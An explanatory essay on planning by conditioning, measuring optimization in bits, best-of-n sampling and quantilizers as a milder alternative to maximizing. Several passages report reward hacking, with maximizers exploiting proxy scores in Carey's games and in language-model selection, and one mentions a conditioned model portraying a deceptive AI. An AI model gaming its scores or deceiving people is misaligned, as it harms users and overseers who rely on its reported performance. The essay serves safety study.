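# Conditioning on Improbable Outcomes: How It Measures Optimization Pressure and Where It Reaches Its Limit

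## Planning by conditioning, and how to count its bits

A predictive model assigns probabilities to things that might happen. A weather model does this for tomorrow's rain, and a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) does it for the next word of a text. Such a model need not have a goal, but a user can still get plans from it by asking a conditional question, such as "If the project succeeded, what did the people running it probably do?" This method is called planning by conditioning. How it behaves depends heavily on how likely success was to begin with, which is usually measured in bits.

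### From a prediction to a plan

The method starts from a probability distribution over whole histories, each consisting of a sequence of actions and the outcome they led to. This is the *prior*, or base distribution, which the model has before anyone imposes a goal. The planner then takes a *condition* as given, such as "the project succeeded", and discards every history in which it is false. The remaining histories keep their relative probabilities, and the planner chooses its actions from them.

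A walker in a corridor passes 40 junctions, turning left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. If the prior treats every turn as a fair coin flip, the probability of reaching the exit is 2^-40, about one in 1.1 trillion. Conditioning on "the walker reached the exit" removes every sequence except the correct one, which serves as a set of directions. The prior already contained the route because it pairs each sequence of turns with its outcome. Conditioning uses that pairing to infer the actions from the outcome.

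The planner can also take the turns one at a time. By Bayes' rule,

P(turn | success) = P(turn) × P(success | turn) / P(success)

For the correct first turn this comes to ½ × 2^-39 / 2^-40, which is 1, and for the wrong one it comes to 0. The important term is P(success | turn), the chance that a plan starting with that turn will succeed. Someone who knows the corridor can write it down immediately, but in most real problems finding it is the hard part.

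Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) call the method planning as inference or control as inference. Levine's tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), presents a version that allows for degrees of success. Each time step has a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal", and the probability of a yes is e^r, where r is the reward at that step (at most zero, so that the probability never exceeds one). Conditioning on a yes at every step weights the prior probability of each history by e raised to its total reward, so histories with lower reward become exponentially rarer. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) uses a single such variable for the whole history, which is closer to the corridor example. Levine also assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, and notes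 that this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior. This works for finding a policy, but counting bits requires keeping the prior and the condition separate, because the count depends on which factors are assigned to each.

When outcomes are random, conditioning on success also means conditioning on good luck, which Levine shows can make a planner reckless. For example, suppose one action always loses 1 point, while another loses nothing half of the time and 100 points the other half. The first gets a weight of e^-1, about 0.37. The second gets about 0.5, since the 100-point loss adds almost nothing to the average weight. A planner with no prior preference therefore picks the gamble about 58% of the time, even though it loses 50 points on average. Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over random outcomes. He fixes this by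 holding the world's randomness at its true probabilities and letting only the choice of actions change, so that the planner compares an average loss of 1 with an average loss of 50.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) point out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and argue that the earlier ones are adequate only where there is little randomness. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) applies the inference to whole policies (rules for acting) and makes each policy's weight depend on its expected return, so that a lucky run no longer counts in its favour. The corridor has no randomness, so all of these versions lead to the same 40 turns.

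### What a condition costs

Conditioning on E sets the probability of every history that doesn't satisfy E to zero. The remaining histories had a total probability of P(E) under the prior, so conditioning divides each of their probabilities by P(E) to make them add up to 1.

The standard way to say how far a new distribution q has moved from a prior p is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy):

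KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

This is an average log-ratio. For each history x, take the new probability over the old one, take the logarithm, and average over histories drawn from the new distribution. When q comes from conditioning p on E, the ratio is 1/P(E) for every surviving history, and the average of a constant is that constant. Hence

KL(prior given E ‖ prior) = log( 1 / P(E) )

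and the equality is exact. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in *bits*, and one bit is one halving of the share of the prior that the condition keeps. With natural logarithms it is in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Both conventions are common, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes, and it is easy to misread a figure by mixing them up.

Reaching the exit of the corridor therefore takes log2(2^40) = 40 bits. Counting junction by junction gives the same total, because each correct turn has probability one half and so takes one bit, and KL divergence adds up over independent parts (a textbook property, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves in an appendix). The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping them makes the formula divide by zero at every history that the condition removed, and the divergence becomes infinite.

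Of all the distributions that guarantee E, the conditioned one has the smallest KL divergence from the prior, log(1/P(E)). *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper about storing the uncertain output of text-scanning software, proves this in an appendix. A planner could also guarantee E by always choosing the same successful plan, but that can take more bits. Suppose the last junction of the corridor made no difference, so that two sequences reached the exit. Conditioning would keep both and take 39 bits. A planner that always chose the same one would be 40 bits from the prior and no more likely to reach the exit.

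The number of bits always depends on the prior. If we replace the coin flips with a prior under which the walker turns correctly 90% of the time, independently at each junction, the walker reaches the exit in about 1.5% of histories. Reaching the exit then takes about 6 bits, even though the corridor and the route are the same.

Bits count luck as well as choice. Winning a lottery at odds of one in a million takes about 20 bits, but if every ticket has the same chance, all 20 bits go into the draw, and conditioning on the win doesn't favor any ticket over another.

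An event that takes many bits to reach by conditioning can still be easy to bring about by other means. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (Kozma and Samotij, 2021) opens with a classical example from the mathematics of random networks. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair among 100 people know each other, and we condition on there being no three people who all know one another. In almost all of the remaining networks, the people split into two camps, and nobody knows anyone else in their own camp. The conditioning produces these camps even though the condition is only about trios. A simple calculation puts the event at around 2,350 bits, so nobody will ever see it by flipping a coin for every pair. Yet anyone who knows about the camps can produce such a network in minutes by dividing the people into two groups and flipping coins only for pairs in different groups.

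### Drawing a sample that meets the condition

To get an actual plan, someone has to draw from the conditioned distribution. The direct way is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing from the prior repeatedly until a draw meets the condition. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method under the name "rewind-and-repeat", with a minimum score as the condition. If a share w of the prior meets the condition, the output distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the prior, and the method takes 1/w draws on average, or 1.1 trillion for the corridor.

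You can also estimate the divergence without knowing w. If the first success comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if the first draw succeeds. Over many runs, the average of these estimates approaches the divergence, log(1/w) in nats.

*Best-of-n* fixes the number of draws in advance: draw n samples from the prior, score each, and keep the one with the highest score. It is a popular way to improve the answers of language models, usually with a second model that supplies the scores by predicting which answers people would prefer. The usual formula for its distance from the prior is

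KL(best-of-n ‖ prior) = log n − (n−1)/n nats

We can derive the formula by ranking every possible output by the share of the prior that scores no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale from 0 to 1. The best of n draws lands below t only if all n do, which has probability t^n, so its density at t is n·t^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the best-of-n distribution gives log n − (n−1)/n.

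For n = 1024, the formula gives about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. Conditioning on the top 1/1024 of the prior takes 10 bits. Best-of-n takes fewer because it doesn't guarantee a result from the top 1/1024. With 1024 draws, the chance that at least one lands there is about 63%, and otherwise the best draw falls a little below it.

The choice between conditioning and best-of-n depends on whether computing or departure from the prior is more limited. Beirami and colleagues compare them by win rate, the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the prior (a tie counts as half). Best-of-1024 wins at most 1024 times in 1025, or about 99.90% of the time. Conditioning on the top 1/1024 takes the same number of draws on average and wins about 99.95% of the time, so it uses computing more efficiently. But if the threshold is lowered until conditioning takes only 8.6 bits, the same as best-of-1024,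 its win rate falls to about 99.87%, so best-of-n is more efficient per bit of departure from the prior.

However, the formula is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved after many papers had used it as an exact equality. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, which is one bit from the prior. The formula grows without limit and already gives 8.6 bits at n = 1024.

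The formula's error depends on how often the same output turns up twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two outputs share a score, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. It is therefore nearly right when n²δ is much smaller than 1. Long essays from a language model usually meet this condition because no particular essay has much probability, but short factual answers don't. In a test with Gemma 9B, a small language model from Google, the formula was already a loose upper bound at around 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability.

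Exact equality requires stronger assumptions. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), there must be infinitely many possible outputs, each with a different score, and the distribution of scores must be continuous and strictly increasing. No real language model with a limit on answer length meets the first assumption. Mroueh also extends the upper bound to cases where several outputs share a score, under a technical assumption that random tie-breaking satisfies.

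The corridor produces ties of this kind. If the score is pass or fail, the best of 1024 random walks reaches the exit with a probability of about one in a billion. Otherwise all 1024 tie at failure, and the selection does nothing. The true divergence is then about eight billionths of a bit, while the formula gives 8.6 bits. A score that counted correct turns would do better, since the best of 1024 walks would typically get about 30 of the 40 right, but that walk still wouldn't reach the exit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that n has to exceed one over the top output's probability to give a good chance of finding that output. In the corridor, this is again 2^40.

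Both procedures start from scratch for each new plan. *Amortization* instead trains a model to produce conditioned samples directly. This moves the search into training, which happens once, and each later plan then takes about as much compute as an ordinary draw.

Anyone who wants an outcome that the prior makes very unlikely must get the 40 bits from either sampling or training, and both have drawbacks. With sampling, the expected number of draws doubles with each additional bit. Training produces a new model, so the plans no longer come from the predictor whose probabilities defined the bits.

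## The view that improbability measures optimization

In the corridor, the 40 bits measure how much the condition narrows the prior. Some writers on AI go further and use the same number to measure how much optimization it takes to reach the exit, regardless of what does the optimizing.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way to measure how much of the space of outcomes a group of them takes up. For a finite list, counting will do. Yudkowsky takes the outcome that actually happened, finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high, and converts this share to bits:

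optimization power = log2( 1 / share of outcomes ranked at least as high )

Someone who gets the second best of eight possible outcomes scores 2 bits, because the share of outcomes at least that good is 2/8, or 2^-2. Getting the worst outcome scores 0, because that share is 1. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes a probability under a prior that describes what would happen without any optimization. The score is then the number of bits it takes to condition that prior on "an outcome at least this good", so it equals the KL divergence in the previous section.

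The measure's main advantage is that an observer can use it without knowing how the system works. A novice watching a chess grandmaster can predict the win but not the moves. Yudkowsky argues that describing something as an optimizer is useful only in cases like this, where we can predict a narrow final outcome better than the steps towards it. Calling a coin that always lands heads an optimizer adds nothing, since "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts just as much.

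The bit also has a physical meaning. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit of entropy must go elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. On this account, optimization moves disorder from things that matter for a goal to things that don't. He accepts that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems, and treats it as a standard to compare practical methods against.

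### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine that optimizes only by making improbable outcomes happen. The machine, called the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you specify heads and flip a coin, you will see heads. The pump has no mind and breaks no physical laws. It performs rejection sampling on possible futures, with their actual probabilities as the prior. If the specified outcome is too unlikely, the pump breaks down before it occurs, so the pump can supply only a limited number of bits of optimization.

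The pump also accepts degrees of preference. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favor of tails. In the essay, a man in a wheelchair tries to use this feature to get his mother out of a burning building. He makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky says in a 2024 note that the story is about how complicated human values are, and was never about what an AI could or couldn't understand.

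The story also supports the idea that the number of bits matters. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters would rescue the mother in 1 case out of 100, and an explosion would throw her clear in 1 case out of 100,000. Wishing for her to be outside the building takes about 6.6 bits, and with the pump, firefighters then rescue her about 99.9% of the time. Wishing for her to be 100 meters away within five seconds takes about 16.6 bits. The pump works the same way, but firefighters cannot move her that fast, so only the explosion is left.

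### Bits as a distance from the training data

A related claim is that the bits of optimization a request needs directly measure how far a language model has to generalize beyond its training distribution. It comes from a debate about asking such models to write the AI safety research of the future.

A simple argument supports this view. If the prior matches the training data, each bit of improbability halves the number of training examples that meet the condition. In a training set of a billion texts, about a million meet a 10-bit condition, but only about one meets a 30-bit condition. Beyond 30 bits, the model has no direct examples, so its output is an extrapolation.

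In the research example, suppose a model assigns a 1-in-32 probability to humanity developing advanced AI without losing control of it. Conditioning on that outcome takes 5 bits, and many of the remaining futures may contain researchers who did useful work. If the model's probability is one in a million, conditioning takes about 20 bits, and most of the remaining futures could be strange. Perhaps an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped AI development, in which case there may be no research to read. Getting research from a calm, well-funded institute would require conditioning on that too, which takes more bits.

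### The count depends on the prior

The measure depends on the prior. In the corridor example, a prior that gives each correct turn a 90% probability cuts the count from 40 bits to about 6.1. A commenter on mattmacdermott's 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that the more you know about how an optimizer works, the less its results surprise you, so with complete knowledge nothing would count as an optimizer. Another commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A prior that reflected this would give sensible scores, but to build it we would already need to know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we hoped to learn from the measure.

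Defenders of the measure reply that the prior should describe a world without the optimizer, so knowing how the optimizer works doesn't change the score. This answers the extreme version of the objection, but it isn't always clear how to remove an optimizer from the prior without changing anything else. Ten coins lying heads up on a table have a probability of 1/1024 if they landed that way by chance, but close to 1 if the prior includes a person who likes to arrange coins heads up.

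A better reply is that the bits move into the prior when it improves. The exit is about 2^33.9 times as likely under the 90% prior as under coin flips, so the better prior already contains 33.9 of the 40 bits, and 6.1 remain. Yudkowsky says something similar about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, when they wrote the program, while the program has to search afresh in every game. He also notes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find them, because they measure from a prior that already includes human intelligence.

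Choosing a prior is less of a problem for planning by conditioning than for the general theory, because the prior is the model's own distribution. But bit counts from different models aren't comparable. A request that takes 6 bits with a strong model may take 40 with a weak one, so a falling count can mean that the model has improved rather than that the goal has become more modest.

### Counting the tail

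Yudkowsky's measure adds up the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. Statisticians do the same when they calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A commenter on the essay objects that this is the wrong quantity for deciding whether an optimizer was involved. If every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1024 tries.

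The objection is correct, and best-of-n shows how much difference it can make. Suppose we want to tell from an output's rank alone whether it was a single draw or the best of 1024. For best-of-n the density at rank t is n·t^(n−1), while for a single draw it is 1 everywhere. An output at the edge of the top 1/1024 is therefore about 377 times as probable under best-of-1024, which is strong evidence but less than the factor of 1024 we might infer from the tail probability. An output at the edge of the top tenth practically rules out best-of-1024, because the ratio there is around 10^-44, even though its score of 3.3 bits may look like weak evidence of selection.

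Anyone who wants to detect an optimizer should compare how probable the exact outcome is with and without one. To measure how good the outcome was, we should instead use the tail, which is the probability of doing at least that well by chance. In a maze, every sequence of 40 random left-or-right turns has probability 2^-40, including the ones that end at a wall, so scoring walkers by the probability of their exact route would give them all 40 bits. Using the tail gives 40 bits to the route that reaches the exit and, if the goal is pass or fail, 0 to all the others.

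The objection hardly arises in planning by conditioning. The planner specifies the tail in advance, for example "a score of at least 90", and nobody is trying to infer from the result whether selection took place.

### The result and the effort

Bits also don't measure how much work went into a result. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two problems. The first is to find the number that, added to one given number, gives another. The second is to find values of true and false for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If a random guess has the same chance of solving either problem, both solutions score the same number of bits. But the first problem takes one subtraction, while nobody knows a fast method for the second that works for every formula. A pocket calculator would therefore score as highly as a revolutionary machine that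 could quickly solve any such formula.

Participants in the same discussion also disagree about resources. One objects that exhaustive search, which tries everything, gets the highest possible score if it has unlimited time. Another replies that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. If the search would take a century and somebody destroys the machine after a year, it has achieved nothing and scores 0. This makes the score well defined, but an algorithm then has no score of its own, since the same search may score differently after ten minutes than after ten years.

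Yudkowsky had conceded most of this by separating optimization power from how impressive a solution is, and by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. Bits alone don't measure that efficiency. They track effort only for a planner that samples at random from the prior. A method that exploits the structure of a problem can reach an equally improbable outcome with less effort, as the two-camps shortcut did for the random network.

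*How to measure optimisation power* raises a different complaint, that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. It argues that an AI would be nothing to fear if its solution took ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but was only slightly better. A commenter replies that the small improvement is due to the problem, not the measure. If solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to get 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. This seems to me a good defense of the measure, but it means that we can infer little about the consequences from a large number of bits until we know how value is spread over the outcomes.

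### Separating choice from luck

Some events are very improbable even though nobody has optimized anything. If each of 20 days is equally likely to be rainy or sunny, a particular sequence, such as rain on the 14th, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th and so on, is ordinary weather. Yet conditioning on that sequence takes 20 bits, about as many as conditioning on a one-in-a-million success.

One way to exclude such cases is to count the bits needed to state the goal. Yudkowsky considers 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly this string. His test is whether assuming such a mind makes the total description shorter. It doesn't here, because stating the supposed goal takes 30 bits, as many as it explains. The sequence of rainy and sunny days fails the test for the same reason. But "all 30 coins landed heads" briefly describes an equally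 improbable event, which may still be pure luck.

The chain rule for probabilities gives a more complete answer. Suppose a history consists of some choices a, followed by chance events, and that E is the condition. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log2( 1 / P(E) ) = log2( P(a | E) / P(a) ) + log2( 1 / P(E | a) )

The ratio P(a | E) / P(a) is how many times more likely the choices a become after conditioning on E, and its logarithm is the number of bits due to choice. P(E | a) is the probability of success given those choices, and its negative logarithm is the number of bits due to luck. Averaging these logarithms over the histories in which E occurs splits the KL divergence into a part for choice and a part for luck. If choices and chance events alternate, the same split applies at every step and the parts add up.

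Suppose a walker succeeds only by turning correctly at 10 two-way junctions and then getting heads on 10 coin flips. Under a prior of random turns, the probability of success is 2^-20, so conditioning on success takes 20 bits. Every conditioned history has the correct turns and 10 heads, and each part accounts for 10 bits. A real planner can copy the turns but can't control the flips, so if it follows the conditioned plan, it succeeds with probability 1 in 1024. That is 1024 times the prior probability, an improvement equal to the 10 bits from the turns.

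The order of events alone can determine how the bits are split between the planner and luck. Suppose success means matching 10 coin flips with 10 guesses. Random guessing succeeds with probability 1/1024, so conditioning on success always takes 10 bits. A planner that sees the coins first can copy them, and so supplies all 10 bits. If it has to guess first, every guess is equally likely to succeed, so the conditioning doesn't favor any of them and luck supplies all 10 bits. The prior probability of success is the same in both games, so we can't tell from that probability alone whether a planner can improve the odds.

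Levine's remedy for reckless planning sets the luck part of this split to zero, so the planner is penalized only for changes in its own choices. In the weather example, by contrast, the planner makes no choices, so all 20 bits are luck and the optimization is zero.

The split helps less with the claim about distance from the training data, where it matters whether the bits are spread over many ordinary events or concentrated in a single rare one. A storm that happens once in a million days takes 20 bits and is pure luck, just like the sequence of rainy and sunny days. But the training data includes many rainy and sunny days, so a model can describe the sequence by combining familiar pieces, while the data may include one such storm or none.

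How much the condition leaves the model to work out also matters. Listing the 40 correct turns of the corridor and stating that "the walker reached the exit" are both 40-bit conditions, but the model only has to repeat the turns in the first case and has to find them in the second. Similarly, a person could pick a run of plausible weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favor strict regulation of AI win an election. Conditioning on that weather leaves the model little to work out because the person has already found the right pattern, although the model might infer that somebody is steering the weather. The distance claim is therefore most convincing when a condition names a rare result and leaves the means open, as planning by conditioning normally does.

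### Rival measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it gives the same result whether the second-best outcome is almost as good as the best or almost worthless. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a replacement that uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to all of them, or doubling them, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change the measure either.

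The post's own proposal measures every utility from the worst outcome. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of the prior's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but it depends heavily on which outcome is the worst, even if that outcome can't happen. If the exit in the corridor is worth 1 and failure 0, all of the prior's expected utility comes from the exit, so the share is 1 and reaching the exit scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1 raises that score to 39 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the proposal because of this sensitivity, though it describes the effect as lowering the score, whereas in the corridor the score rises.

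The post also examines an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who turns utilities into probabilities by making the probability of each outcome proportional to 2^utility. An efficient code for these probabilities gives better outcomes shorter descriptions, so maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing expected description length in bits. The equivalence is exact, but as a measure of optimization it only relabels utility, because one bit is one unit of utility. If reaching the exit has a utility 1 higher than failing, it saves 1 bit, and raising that difference to 100 makes the same exit save 100 bits.

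One commenter on the post doubts that optimization needs utilities, and treats it as movement up a ranking. On that view, utilities are necessary only when an agent has to choose between gambles, such as a safe but modest gain and a risky large one. Planning by conditioning on a yes-or-no event such as "the walker reached the exit" fits this view, since there are only two ranks and Yudkowsky's count of bits can be computed from a ranking alone. If the degree of success matters, the planner has to choose a threshold for what counts as success, and the number of bits depends on that threshold.

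## The view that mild conditioning is safer than maximizing

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor argued that a planner should set its threshold for success fairly low. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by a score, such as expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the prior. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best 10% of what the prior would have produced. This is the same as conditioning on "the score was in the top q", so it takes log2(1/q) bits. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the prior. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action the prior allows.

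The reason for holding back is that scores leave things out. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders rarely crash the market, so a system that picks from the better things they do will rarely crash it either, even if crashes aren't included in the score.

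### The 1/q bound

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the prior, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Conditioning divides each surviving probability by q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now take any cost c(a) that the score ignores and that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

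A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the prior, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Each further bit halves q and doubles the bound. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

Suppose human traders do an average of $100 of unscored harm per decision. A 0.01-quantilizer then does an average of at most $10,000 per decision. All of the humans' $100 average might come from one action that they take once in a billion decisions and that does $100 billion of damage. If this action has the highest score, a maximizer takes it every time, while the 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in 10 million decisions.

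Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same protection gets a higher expected score. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior, and all the hidden cost lay on that action, the strategy would break the cost bound. So a strategy can only satisfy the bound for every possible cost by keeping every action within 1/q times its prior probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by raising the probability of the top-ranked actions to the cap, in order, until the total reaches 1. Best-of-n obeys a similar cap, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely. Conditioning on the top 1/1024 had a slightly higher win rate than best-of-1024 because it makes full use of the cap of 1024 that both share.

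Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the bound as a guarantee about true performance, which can help in choosing q. If the score never underestimates an action, and the prior's average hidden loss is at most k, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 50 − 0.5 = 49.5. The top 10% guarantees 95 − 5 = 90, the top 1% guarantees 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, and the top 0.1% guarantees only about −400. The best guarantee in this example comes from the top 10%, which is 3.3 bits of conditioning. Beyond that, each extra bit adds less to the average score than the one before but doubles the possible loss.

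The bound also helps with an old worry that a system designed to settle for "good enough" might build a maximizer, because that is a very effective way to reach any fixed standard. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under its prior. If that prior probability is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one with probability at most one in 10,000 per decision.

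But the bound covers a single choice, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. In the corridor, for example, a ½-quantilizer that treats each junction as a separate decision uses one bit at a time. No turn becomes more than twice as likely, but after 40 junctions the correct route is 2^40 times as likely as it was. This is a problem if the damage comes from a particular combination of individually harmless choices, but not if harms simply add up across decisions, since each at most doubles. Treating the whole plan as one action restores the bound, though the planner then has to spread its few bits over the entire plan.

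### Norms that nobody wrote down

Adjusting an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce things that resemble its training data, produces a normal-looking cat when given the caption "cat". *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that the same difference exists between agents. Its main example is the decision transformer, a model trained on recorded games and their scores. To get good play, the user conditions it on a high score, and it plays like a human who got one.

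According to the post, mild conditioning is safer because human records contain norms that the objective may lack. If the people in the training data never knock over vases, a model of their behavior is unlikely to knock one over, whatever score the user asks for. The 1/q bound makes this more precise. If the model gives a broken vase a probability of one in a million, conditioning on the top 5% of scores raises it to at most one in 50,000.

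The post compares three ways to condition on the score. The user can ask for a fixed score, ask for a high percentile of the scores seen so far, or weight each action by e raised to its reward, as in Levine's tutorial. The post's preferred method is the percentile one, which it treats as a quantilizer. It describes the exponential weighting as much more aggressive. Suppose an action has a prior probability of one in a billion and a reward of 30, and all others have a reward of 0. The weight e^30 is about 10 trillion, so the planner chooses the one-in-a-billion action more than 99.9% of the time.

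The post presents its safety case as a set of suggestive arguments and lists several weaknesses. The model may behave strangely in situations unlike its training data, and deception may look similar to ordinary good behavior. The model is also limited to what top humans can do unless it learns from its own outputs, and that learning could gradually make broken vases look normal. The argument works only if the model assigns a very low probability to a broken vase, and a lack of broken vases in the data doesn't guarantee this.

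### Tests against maximizers and imitators

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a proxy score that differs from true performance. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling over, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and true performance is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and score forever.

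The prior in each game was a set of human demonstrations: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by proxy score and trained small neural networks to copy the top fraction q. The plotted results are for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the paper's methods description gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5. For comparison, he trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner to maximize the proxy.

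The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every game, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where q = 0.01 did much better and larger values of q made little difference. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

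Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee, so the poor result there is awkward for the theory. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples from the prior and only approximated the target distribution. They may also have had too little data, because the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. In Video Pinball the proxy score did not clearly rise as q fell, which suggests that the networks never learned to play like the better demonstrations. The experiments therefore show clearly that maximizing a bad proxy is worse than copying people, but they provide weaker evidence on whether a little selection improves on copying.

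Later work with larger models gives better evidence for mild selection. *Soft* best-of-n picks one of n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked, while ordinary best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested soft best-of-n with a scoring model whose scores were deliberately made wrong for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From around n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen softness got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

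Selection can also be too mild. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used soft selection to choose among 75 candidate actions from a robot-control model. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest version lost most of that gain.

### Does the safety come at the price of the power?

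A common criticism is that a quantilizer is safe only to the extent that it is useless. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers asking a model trained on human text how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a good person, so it won't take over the world, but it won't solve quantum chemistry either. Both outcomes are improbable under the prior, and lowering q makes both more likely. The model may then portray a more brilliant biologist than any alive, an ordinary biologist on their best day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn adds that the gain is only log(1/q) bits and takes a lot of computation.

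One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize without any model of normal behavior, in cases where the prior is safe and the task needs little filtering. They were not meant to make generative models safer. The commenter considers the trade-off between power and safety less important than the risk that the prior was unsafe to begin with.

Both sides are right about different tasks. Suppose good plans have prior probability g, and catastrophic plans that also score well have prior probability b. To get a good plan reliably, we need q to be about g, and the probability of catastrophe can then be as high as b/g. If one human plan in 1,000 is good enough and one in a billion is catastrophic, this bound is one in a million, and quantilizing makes plans much more useful at little risk. But if a good plan requires a one-in-a-billion scientific breakthrough,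 the bound is 1 and gives no protection. Jermyn's objection is therefore strongest for the tasks that people most want powerful AI to do.

### Costs without a limit

Another commenter on Jermyn's post objects that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action can be arbitrarily large. The bound requires only that the *average* cost under the prior be finite, so an action can be arbitrarily harmful if it is correspondingly rare. But this average is hard to know. A disaster with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of 10^15 adds a million to the average, but would almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples. Jermyn replies that he doubts there are useful bounds on the cost.

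Carey shows that unlimited hidden benefits cause trouble too. Suppose a human takes action A half the time, with a hidden benefit of a million, and action B the other half, with a hidden harm of a million. The human's average hidden loss is zero. But if B scores slightly higher than A, a ½-quantilizer always chooses B and loses a million every time. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. When harms have a limit and benefits don't, either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee. Quantilizers have the best guarantee only when the score can't underestimate an action by more than a fixed amount.

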